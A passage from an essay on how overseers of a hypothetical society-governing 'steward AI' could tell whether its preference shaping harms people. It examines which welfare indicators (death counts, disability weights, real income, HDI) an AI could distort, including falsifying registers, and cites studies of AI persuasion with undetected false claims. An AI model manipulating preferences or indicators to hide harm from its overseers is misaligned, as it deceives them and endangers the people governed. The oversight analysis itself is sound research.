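The study shows that reports can rank populations wrongly, but it is weak evidence of adaptation. Respondents were asked about a past diagnosis, not how they felt. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so people without a doctor have nothing to report, however much they care about their health. Under-reporting happens in rich countries too, and Onur and Velamuri note that an English study found it to a similar degree. A steward's overseers would need to know the cause before choosing a remedy, but the cause matters less for detecting a problem, because a blood pressure cuff gives the same reading whether people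 lack a doctor or have stopped caring about the risk of a stroke.

Self-reports still contain information that doctors miss. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* describes a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, which found that in the great majority of studies, people's ratings of their own health improved predictions of who would die. Sen himself accepted that for some conditions, such as headache or nausea, the feeling is part of the illness. But the mortality studies usually compare people within one population, where someone who rates their health "poor" is likely to be sicker than a neighbour who rates it "good". They do not show that two populations mean the same thing by "good". Overseers could probably still use self-ratings to find the worst-off people under a steward at a given time, but self-ratings would be much weaker evidence of whether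 everyone was better off than ten years earlier.

### Widows, widowers and missing women

Sen's best-known example of women who did not complain comes from Singur, near Calcutta. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the area in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. According to Sen, the survey found that widowers reported ill health far more often than widows, although he thought the widows were more deprived. He took this to mean that the widows had learned to expect little and to play down their ailments.

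The two groups may have differed in other ways. Jensen reports in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* that, in a later period, about 55% of Indian women aged 60 and over were widows, while about 15% of men that age were widowers, partly because husbands were on average about six years older than their wives. Widows could therefore include many fairly young and healthy women, so a fair comparison would have to match the two groups by age.

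In the 2025 survey, Indian women as a whole reported 26% more ailments than men, according to Down To Earth's *State of Health*. If the widows of 1944 were typical of women then, the pattern has changed since, perhaps because women now have more schooling and see doctors more often. But reports alone cannot show whether women still under-report illness, because they could be sicker than men by a wider margin than their answers suggest.

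In articles published in 1990 and 1992, Sen compared the number of women in a population with the number of men. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care, so a shortage of women suggests that women get less. The number of missing women is M × (r₀ − r₁), where M is the number of men, r₀ is the ratio of women to men in a population that treats them alike, and r₁ is the observed ratio. If a country had 100 million men, an r₀ of 1.05 and an r₁ of 0.94, it would be missing 11 million women.

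The result depends on the benchmark, and a woman counted as missing may not have died young. *Why Are Older Women Missing in India?* attributes part of the shortage to sex-selective abortion and part to excess deaths among girls, and traces both to parents' preference for sons. It also cites Anderson and Ray, who argue that excess female deaths continue after childhood. An analyst needs death rates by age and sex to tell these causes apart.

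An opinion survey would have been a poor way to discover any of this. Many parents who fed or treated their sons better presumably thought they were doing right, and the daughters who died could not answer. Approval has this weakness as a check even when no one shapes preferences, because pollsters can question only survivors.

The overall death rate might not have revealed the problem either, because death rates can fall for everyone while girls still die at a higher rate than they should. Bihar ranks in the middle of the table for men and near the bottom for women, and an average would hide that difference. Overseers of a steward AI would have to compare groups as well as watch totals, and they would need some idea beforehand of which groups to compare.

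### Contentment that may be accurate

Disability is a harder case for trusting external measures over what people report. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and outsiders sometimes attribute this to adaptation. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reasoning is circular. A preference counts as a bad adaptation only if the thing preferred is worse than the alternative, and whether disability makes a life worse is the question in dispute. If outsiders may discount any testimony that conflicts with their view, no disabled person could provide evidence against it. Barnes accepts that a disability can be bad in particular respects, but denies that this implies the person is worse off overall.

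Her objection applies to some of the measures that overseers might use. Erikson's Swedish interviewers asked people whether they could run 100 metres. A man who uses a wheelchair will always answer no, so an index built on such questions will count him as badly off whatever he thinks of his life. If a steward AI built ramps and lifts but the number of wheelchair users stayed the same, the index would not improve, whereas it would improve if fewer disabled people were born.

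Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) may be the best reply available. She agrees that adapting to circumstances is not suspect in itself, and she does not treat people who have adapted as incapable of choosing for themselves. On her account, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and we would expect her to give it up in better ones. A woman who eats last and least because her family expects it would probably eat more if the expectation went away. Many wheelchair users remain content when they have money, company and accessible buildings, so Khader's test gives no reason to discount their reports of contentment. She also wants outsiders who suspect an adaptive preference to deliberate with the person concerned before acting.

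Her account still requires some view of what basic flourishing includes, so it does not resolve the disagreement with Barnes. Its last condition would also be hard to apply under a steward AI. To find out what people would want in better conditions, they have to live in those conditions for a while, and the steward might control whether anyone could. Deliberation has a similar problem if the steward has shaped the views people bring to it.

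Barnes's argument has much less force against death rates. People who have lived with a disability can report what it is like, and they often know more about it than those who pity them, but no one can report from experience that dying in infancy was no loss. The argument also matters less when a bad reading leads only to an inquiry, because the investigators can ask disabled people whether anything is wrong and accept the answer.

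### Independent measures and visible errors

Deaths and blood pressure readings pass these tests as measures that do not depend on approval, but several measures that look just as solid fail, including hospital admissions. The South First reports 92 admissions a year per thousand people in Kerala and 29 in India as a whole. Among children under five, the rates are 128 and 34. People go to hospital only if they think they need to and can get there, so an official who took admissions as a measure of sickness would wrongly conclude that Kerala had the least healthy children in the country. If the villagers in the earlier example had come to regard medicine as an indulgence, admissions would fall, and the steward could present the fall as an improvement in health. Diagnoses also depend on people seeking care. A blood pressure survey avoids this problem only if interviewers go to people's homes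 and measure a random sample, including those who see no reason to take part.

The Indian cases also give some support to the premise that a serious value error would probably change an indicator. Governments in Bihar provided poor schools and clinics for decades, and its infants died at almost five times the rate of Kerala's. Son preference was widespread and sincere, yet it still showed in the numbers of women and girls. Both effects were large enough for an analyst to find without a theory of what had gone wrong, as long as deaths were honestly reported.

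These cases are not a fair sample, however, because Sen and others chose them for the contradiction between deaths and what people said. The method could not have found a society's errors if they caused no extra deaths. The cases show that serious errors can change an indicator, but the premise makes the stronger claim that they probably would. Unless Vasanti's husband had killed or badly injured her, her marriage would not have affected life expectancy figures, and a state with many such marriages could still rank high in the table.

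## When AI users' judgements and measured outcomes differ

Sen had to compare Indian states as he found them, but researchers who study AI users can randomly assign who gets the AI, then compare people's opinions of its effect with the measured effect. No present AI system governs a society, so these experiments cover only a small part of what a steward could do. Participants fixed software, practised maths, chatted with an AI companion or decided whether to give money to charity.

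Mistaken beliefs, changed preferences and worse welfare are easy to confuse. A villager who says that closing the clinic has not harmed her family may be mistaken about the outcome, or she may know the facts but have stopped caring about medicine, which is a changed preference. A changed preference doesn't always leave people worse off, since they can also come to want things that are good for them. The most worrying case for a steward's overseers is a changed preference combined with worse welfare, which an experiment can detect only if it measures both preferences and welfare.

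### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on the software projects in the trial. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and for almost every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, but afterwards the programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

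No programmer did the same task both with and without AI, so none could compare the two directly. They got the average effect of AI wrong, but they were better at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. People under a steward AI might likewise know which of two clinics was worse without knowing whether the steward had improved clinics overall.

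The programmers also supplied the measured times, by noting how long they had spent on each task. But like the answers to Erikson's survey questions, these notes were descriptions rather than ratings, and Becker and colleagues could check many of them against screen recordings. The researchers did not test whether anyone's preferences had changed or whether anyone was worse off. Some programmers found the work less effortful with AI, and it can be reasonable to spend longer on a task if it is easier.

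The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the first trial, began a second in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The table shows the change in time per task when programmers could use AI, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, first trial | −39% |
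| Machine-learning experts' forecast, first trial | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast, first trial | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards, first trial | −20% |
| Measured, first trial | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Measured, second trial, returning programmers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured, second trial, new programmers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The later measurements suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, though this may be partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, since AI may help most with the missing tasks and people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed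 the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a large gain. This suggests that they had some idea of where AI helped.

The programmers may have been right to prefer the newer tools, but their reluctance to work without them made it harder to measure the tools' effects. A steward's overseers could face the same problem, because they would have no comparison group if nobody was willing to try living without one of its services.

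### Students who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Teachers first went over a maths topic. Students then practised with an ordinary chatbot, a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or only textbooks and notes. The researchers assigned each class to one of these conditions at random. Finally, everyone sat an exam without help.

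Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group during practice but 17% lower on the exam. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher during practice and about the same on the exam. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, explains that most students with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer, which it got right only 51% of the time.

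According to The Hechinger Report, students with the ordinary chatbot did not think it had made them learn less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, although they had not. Both groups therefore judged the AI's effect too favourably. The trial covered one subject at one school and only four 90-minute practice sessions, so it cannot show whether the students would eventually have noticed their mistake.

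A headteacher who distrusted the students' opinions and relied on their practice scores instead would have been even more misled. Those scores did not depend on anyone's attitude to the chatbot, but the students had earned them with its help. Overseers would make the same mistake if they judged people's abilities by work that the steward had helped them do.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, found a similar split among 26,811 Chinese secondary school students over 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, while their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. AI use was not randomly assigned, so the estimates depend on students who took it up at different times being otherwise comparable. Scores in the high-school and college entrance exams also fell, by 18% and 24%, but the full loss appeared only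 after about two years, so entrance exams alone would have understated it until then.

However, users' judgements are sometimes accurate. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it earlier scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than those who had not, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Their estimates of how much AI had changed their scores were close to the measured effect, but students who had not had AI overestimated how much it would have helped them.

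The undergraduates learned more than the Turkish students, possibly because their most common request to the AI was for an explanation. Both groups thought well of the AI, and only a test taken without it showed which group's opinion was right.

### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured changes in what people wanted. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's friendliness by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern in its internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour such as joking and claiming to have feelings. A multiplier, λ, set how much of the vector they added, from −1 for the coldest version to +1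 for the warmest. They randomly assigned each person one of five versions and either personal matters or British politics to talk about.

The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0), and personal conversations with political ones. All rows except the last use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Personal minus political |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
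| How likeable it was | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

Wanting and liking diverged over the month. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People's sadness when conversations ended grew by about two points a week, and faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern.

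The study also included a behavioural measure of attachment. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% chose to. The warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average on this measure, so the evidence that warmth changed what people wanted comes mainly from their own reports.

For the warm versions, preferences changed without a detectable change in welfare. The confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large benefit or harm within a month is unlikely. Social health did not change detectably either.

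The personal conversations come closest to a case where a preference changed and welfare got worse. They increased people's intention to seek AI companionship and left them in slightly worse emotional health than people who had talked about politics. The difference would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. It may also reflect a missed benefit rather than a harm. Kirk and colleagues had a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. People who had discussed personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health as that group, while those who had discussed politics had better emotional health. But people were not randomly assigned to the studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

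Welfare measures in this field are mostly self-reports. Kirk and colleagues used questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) also used rating scales for loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. As with self-rated health in India, the scores could improve because people's standards had shifted. A record of how often someone slept badly or met friends would be less affected by shifting standards, though it would miss the loneliness people feel in company.

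A month may also be too short for harm to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers adjusted for the dropout, but they could not rule out that people who were already becoming isolated had turned to the chatbot. Random assignment would help. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned some people to the companion Replika and others to an activity without AI, but it lasted only three weeks, and keeping people in their groups for a year would be much harder.

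Developers usually train models on ratings of single conversations. Kirk and colleagues point out that these ratings overstate how much people will like a warm AI after a few weeks. Laukkonen and colleagues object more generally that preference-based training does not favour any value system over another, and that what people prefer may not be what helps them flourish. They would still let users choose their AI system. But a month with a warm AI made people want more AI companionship, so that choice may depend partly on the system a person already has, as in Carroll and colleagues' model.

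### Persuasion and real money

An AI may influence people's actions as well as their survey answers, so overseers may not be able to rely on either to learn what people wanted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both kinds of influence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In one of their experiments, AI models and elite debaters argued for British policies by text, and the AI models moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In another, 2,888 people chatted with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or about something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

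These people gave away real money, so they were not just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. It is less clear whether their preferences changed. Hackenburg and colleagues had told Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, and some donors may have already wanted to help children and learned of a way to do it. The experiment shows that behaviour changed, which could be due to new beliefs, new preferences or both. It did not measure whether anyone was better or worse off.

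Some of the new beliefs in the policy experiments may have been false. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation therefore probably has little lasting effect. But a steward AI could talk to people every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's influence may depend on how often people talk to it. In Kirk and colleagues' study, one conversation had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month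 later, but a month of regular conversations did.

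## Which indicators preference shaping can still reach

When people's preferences change, the way they live changes too, and the doctors, officials and survey respondents who decide how to measure their lives belong to the same population. An indicator that looks objective can therefore still depend on people's attitudes, and few published welfare figures depend only on the state of the world.

Preference shaping can affect a welfare indicator in four ways. It can change the answers people give to interviewers or doctors, the definition of what counts as illness, poverty or a year of schooling, and the weights that set how much of one loss equals a given amount of another. It can also change behaviour, because people with new wants eat, work, spend and die differently.

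Many overall verdicts on welfare have the form V = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …, where each n is the recorded number of people in some condition and each w is a weight. Reports and definitions affect n, and people's judgements of severity affect w, so shaping these can change V even if nobody's condition has changed. Shaping can also change behaviour, which changes the real number of people in each condition. If it leads villagers to stop taking sick children to a clinic and more children die, the recorded death rate rises but is still accurate.

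| Indicator | Report | Definition | Weight | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes | Almost none | Very little | None in a count | Risk-taking, refusing treatment |
| Diagnosed illness | Strong, since patients must seek care | Strong, through diagnostic thresholds | None in a count | Diet, smoking, exercise |
| Disability-adjusted life years | Through the illness data | Through the list of conditions | Strong | As for deaths and illness |
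| Real income | Some, through household surveys | What counts as income | Strong, through spending shares | Working, saving, buying |
| Body height | None if someone measures it | Almost none | None | How parents feed and care for children |
| Years of schooling | Some, if people state their own | What counts as a school | None in a count | Leaving school early |
| Fertility | Very little | Very little | None in a count | Very strong |

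Preference shaping affects death counts and height least. The total number of deaths is safer than the number from each cause, because a doctor has to judge whether an old man died of age or of a heart condition that someone should have treated. Life expectancy is almost as safe as the total, since statisticians calculate it from death rates at each age, without using anyone's preferences. The AI could still falsify the death registers, but it would not need to change anyone's preferences to do that. Adult height responds slowly because it depends on food and disease in childhood, so overseers would learn more quickly from measuring children.

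Birth rates are hard to corrupt but also hard to interpret. If a steward made people stop wanting children, the fall in births would show clearly in the birth register. But birth rates also fall when women gain schooling and contraception, so overseers could not tell from the register whether anyone was worse off.

### How surveys of the public set disability weights

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) combine death and illness in one number. They are the main unit of the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares health losses around the world. Researchers multiply the years that people live with an illness by a disability weight, then add the years that people lose by dying early. The weight ranges from 0, for full health, to 1, for a loss as bad as death.

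A small group of health professionals chose the weights for the 1996 version. For the 2010 version, Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked the public instead (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different health problems and chose the healthier one.

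The researchers then worked out how far apart the conditions were from how often respondents agreed. Their statistical model, a probit regression, amounts to this:

P(respondent calls person i healthier than person j) = Φ(βᵢ − βⱼ)

β is each condition's position on a common scale, where higher values mean better health, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If respondents split evenly, the two conditions are equally bad. If 84% choose the same person, the conditions are one unit apart, and if about 98% do, they are two units apart.

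These distances do not show how any condition compares with death, so Salomon and colleagues asked some of the online respondents to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent disease. If a respondent thought that preventing 2,000 lifelong cases of an illness did as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, that answer implied a weight of 0.5 for the illness. These questions covered only 30 of the 220 conditions. Researchers asked people in four European countries similar questions in 2013, but the answers did not seem valid, so Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) kept the earlier ones in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*. How the study weighs illness against death therefore depends on the opinions of some people who chose to answer an online survey in 2010 and 2011.

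Salomon and colleagues did not rely on patients because people with chronic conditions may adapt to them, so their answers could make the loss of health look too small. Asking the general public avoids that problem when only the patients have adapted, but it would not help if a steward AI had shaped everyone's preferences, including those of the healthy respondents.

The surveys are still partly protected from preference shaping because respondents judge who is healthier, not whose life is better. Someone can come to accept deafness without thinking that deaf people have perfect hearing. Salomon and colleagues expected judgements of health to vary less between cultures than judgements of welfare. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75.

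But small changes in wording can change a disability weight a lot. Complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033 in the 2010 study and 0.215 in the 2013 one, after researchers added the effects of social isolation to the descriptions of severe hearing loss. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after they added incontinence to its description. The new descriptions were probably better, but the changes also show how much the weights depend on what respondents have in mind, which a steward could influence without changing the questionnaire.

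Suppose a steward moves money from ear clinics to ambulances. In one year, the ambulances save 20 people who would each have lost 40 years of life, a gain of 800 years, but another 10,000 people go completely deaf. Their loss in that year is 330 years under the old weight, so the policy looks like a success. Under the new weight the loss is 2,150 years, and the policy looks like a failure even though the same number of people died and went deaf.

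One defence is to take the weights from people whose preferences the steward has not shaped. The Global Burden of Disease study already does something like this, though for other reasons. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which uses the study's 2021 edition, describes how researchers apply the same weights in every location, based on surveys in nine countries and online. A steward that governed one country could do little to change those weights.

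However, there are good reasons to want local weights. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people in Japan, whose weights differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two for 55 of 226 conditions. In *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) questioned whether the global weights represent the preferences of poor communities, and surveyed one in Cape Town. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites their survey as evidence that the global weights still diverge substantially from such preferences, even though the weights now come from the public instead of an expert panel. Local weights would reflect these preferences better, but a steward could influence them more easily. The best compromise may be a local survey from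 before the steward took office.

Such a survey would go out of date. British researchers have twice asked the public how bad different health problems are by asking how much life they would give up to avoid them. In 1993, people rated trouble with mobility as worse than anxiety and depression, but in the recent survey the order was reversed, according to *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research. The methods also differed, which may explain some of the change. The researchers recommend using the recent answers because those best capture what the population now prefers. That is sensible for a health service, but if a steward AI had shaped those preferences, the same rule would carry its influence into later decisions about health.

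### How tastes enter real income

Money income is fairly simple to count, but real income is money income divided by a price index, which gives each price a weight. Statisticians usually base the weights on the share of people's budgets that goes to each item. Suppose the villagers spend half their money on medicine and half on festivals. The price of medicine then doubles, the price of festivals stays the same, and incomes rise from 100 to 120. The index rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and real income falls to 120 / 1.5 = 80.

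Now suppose that before the price rise, a steward had persuaded the villagers to spend only a tenth of their money on medicine. The index rises to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, and real income rises to about 109. Prices and money incomes are the same as in the first case, and the statistician has made no mistake in either, but real income now rises 9% instead of falling 20% because the villagers had learned to want different things.

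International comparisons have the same difficulty. The income figures in the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for most countries, use conversion rates from surveys of the prices of matched goods. The latest round covered 176 economies in 2021 (UNDP, *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes*, 2025). *The Empirical Welfare Content of International Price and Income Comparisons* (2025) interprets such comparisons using a reference consumer constructed from the data. Her expenditure function, the least money she would need to reach a given level of satisfaction at given prices, sets bounds on the cost of living. This makes explicit the assumption that the comparison is correct for someone with her tastes. Overseers might prefer a reference consumer with the tastes people had before the steward began governing.

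Comparing welfare between two years is harder when tastes have changed in between. *Consumer Welfare Under Individual Heterogeneity* (2023) shows how to estimate the welfare effects of technical change on a society whose members want different things, but assumes that each person's preferences are stable over time. *A Response to Economics as Gauge Theory* (2021) allows preferences to change, which requires a "welfare map" that matches each basket of goods at one time with a basket that counts as equally good at another. The simplest map treats baskets that cost the same as equally good. If prices do not change, this gives a price index of exactly 1, however much tastes have changed. Other maps give different answers, and sales figures alone do not seem to be enough to determine which map is right.

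Even when people's tastes are fixed, their total demand may not show whether they are better off. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) points out that different populations can produce the same total demand at every price. In one of its examples, an analyst who sees only that demand cannot tell whether a price change has made people better or worse off. Overseers who want to know whether the villagers still get medicine would do better to count the doses than to infer it from demand.

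### An index that stays level while lives get shorter

UNDP sets the weights in the Human Development Index itself, so a steward could not change them by influencing a survey. But the index still has weights, and they let a gain in one area hide a loss in another. UNDP converts life expectancy, schooling and income to indices between 0 and 1, then takes their geometric mean:

HDI = (I_health × I_education × I_income)^(1/3)

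The health index is (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20). The income index is [ln(income) − ln(100)] / [ln(75,000) − ln(100)], where income is per person in 2021 international dollars. Because of the logarithm, each extra dollar counts for less as people get richer.

Suppose life expectancy under a steward AI falls from 72 years to 68.75. The health index falls from 52/65 = 0.80 to 48.75/65 = 0.75. Schooling has not changed, so it drops out of the calculation. If the income index was 0.70, the product of the health and income indices was 0.56, and raising the income index to 0.56/0.75 ≈ 0.747 restores it. A 36% rise in income, from about $10,290 to $14,020, therefore returns the total to its previous level even though people are dying more than three years earlier.

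The starting point is realistic. India had a life expectancy of 72.5 years and an income of $10,332 per person in 2025, according to Outlook India's *India Crosses High Human Development Threshold* (2026).

The income needed to offset the loss depends on how rich the society is:

| Income index before | Income per person | Extra income that offsets 3.25 years | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
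| 0.40 | $1,410 | $270 | 19% |
| 0.70 | $10,290 | $3,730 | 36% |
| 0.90 | $38,690 | $18,870 | 49% |

This feature dates from 2010, when UNDP replaced a simple average with the geometric mean. On today's scales, the simple average would put the offset at 39% of income in all three rows. The economist Martin Ravallion argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the change had greatly reduced the implicit weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not realise it.

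Francisco Rodriguez defended the index by arguing that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that Rodriguez also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, which is puzzling if trade-offs do not matter. Rodriguez's defence would be little use to a steward's overseers, because if they watched only the total, some amount of income would cancel a loss of life whether or not anybody had intended it to.

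In the Human Development Index, a country's strength in one component can already make up for weakness in another. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Saint Kitts and Nevis scores 0.840 and Costa Rica 0.833, although people in Costa Rica live 8.7 years longer, because Saint Kitts and Nevis has higher income and more schooling. Income above $75,000 per person adds nothing to the score, which limits how much it can make up for, but only nine countries had passed that level in 2023.

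A score can also rise while some people become worse off. The global index rose by 0.001 in 2025, while the number of people in multidimensional poverty rose for the first time since UNDP began publishing that measure in 2010, according to Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026). The poverty measure counts people who lack several things at once, such as adequate nutrition, schooling and clean water.

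Preference shaping can also affect an indicator through its definition. UNDP chose 85 years as the top of its health scale because it considered this a realistic aspiration for many countries. If a steward led people to think of 75 years as a full life, officials might lower the top of the scale to match. A life expectancy of 68.75 years would then give a health index of 48.75/55, or about 0.89, up from 0.80 even though people's lives had become shorter.

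Overseers should therefore set a separate alarm for each component, not for the total. This will produce more false alarms, but a three-year fall in life expectancy would trigger an alarm even with a strict threshold.

### Lives that people have willingly shortened

The hardest case for the proposal is one in which answers are accurate, definitions are unchanged and weights are public, but people's preferences have shifted to accept worse results. Suppose that a steward AI has encouraged boldness for twenty years, and people now accept dangers their parents would have refused. They ride without helmets, take risky jobs for good pay and turn down treatment that would take up a summer. In a population of a million adults, deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 4,000. The registers are accurate, and anyone can see the change. But the people taking the risks say that they prefer shorter, fuller lives.

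Theories of welfare differ on whether this is a loss. The new way of life gives people what they now want, though perhaps not what they would have wanted without interference. A hedonist would weigh the extra enjoyment against the lost years. Even objective list theorists might disagree with one another, since some would list adventure or self-direction alongside a long life.

People also shorten their lives for reasons that most of us respect. A woman of ninety may refuse another operation, and a firefighter may accept a dangerous job because it saves others. Overseers who treated every such death as evidence of a value error would in effect insist that the longest life is always the best.

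There are still reasons to distrust the new attitude. Surveys will again reach only survivors. Unlike someone who regrets taking a dull job and can leave it, a person killed in a fall has no chance to reconsider. Khader's test for adaptive preferences would be hard to apply here too, since these people may never have lived without the steward's encouragement.

A breakdown of the deaths could narrow the dispute. If infant deaths have doubled too, nobody can say that the infants chose a fuller life, and the same is true of bystanders killed by reckless drivers. Overseers could also check whether the extra deaths are concentrated among people with few other ways to earn a living, and whether attitudes changed before or after the steward's campaign. These checks would not settle whether a willing adult has lost anything by dying at 60, but they would show how many of the deaths raise that question.

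The dispute becomes more serious when officials put a price on risk. Economists often value safety by how much extra pay people want for accepting danger. If workers want $500 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the implied value of preventing one death is $500 / 0.0001 = $5 million. A programme of guard rails that costs $2 million for each life it saves is then worth building. If the steward shapes workers to accept the same risk for $50, the implied value falls to $500,000, and the same guard rails no longer appear worth building. The steward could cite an honest analysis for leaving them out, and more people would die as a result.

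A count of deaths would still rise in this case, but people would judge the deaths worth it because of preferences the steward had shaped. Shaping can therefore corrupt raw counts less than any other indicator. It can most easily corrupt verdicts that weigh or assign value to those counts. Overseers can open an inquiry based on the count alone and debate what the deaths mean during the inquiry, provided that they have not themselves come to see early death as normal.

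## What belongs on the list

Death counts are less affected by preference shaping than most measures, but the overseers of a steward AI would still have to decide what else to monitor. Philosophers have proposed several different lists of what is good for people, and some think nobody should set a fixed list.

The standard statement of the objective list theory is in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His examples of good things are moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. His bad things include being betrayed, manipulated, slandered or deceived, losing one's liberty or dignity, and enjoying cruelty. He writes only that a list "might include" these, and he doesn't argue for any of them.

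Parfit takes the theory seriously because getting what you want does not always seem to make you better off. Suppose someone offers to inject you with a drug that feels neither good nor bad but gives you a very strong desire for another dose every morning, and you will never run out. If welfare is the sum of your fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, the injection benefits you, because the daily desires soon outweigh your wish not to be an addict. Parfit finds this implausible. The same kind of sum applies to Bob, whose initial objection to conspiracy theories counted very little against the AI.

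A defender of the desire theory can reply that only global preferences count, meaning preferences about one's life, or part of it, as a whole. You would rather not become an addict, and afterwards you would rather stop being one, so the injection is bad for you. Parfit prefers this version of the theory. But it gives the right answer only because the addict regrets the addiction, and a steward that also shaped people's global preferences could prevent that regret.

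Parfit also borrows John Rawls's case of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass on lawns. The man knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. If only his informed preferences determine what is good for him, counting grass may be the best life for him. Anyone who cannot accept that conclusion has a reason to think some things are good for people whatever they prefer, though Parfit does not choose between the theories.

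### Where the lists disagree

John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), named seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), named accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations and what he called the components of human existence, such as autonomy, liberty, and working limbs and senses. Griffin began from what informed people desire, so his list conflicts less with the desire theory than Finnis's does.

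Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten capabilities, which are things that people are able to do or be. She thinks a just society must guarantee each of them to every citizen up to some threshold:

- life of a normal length
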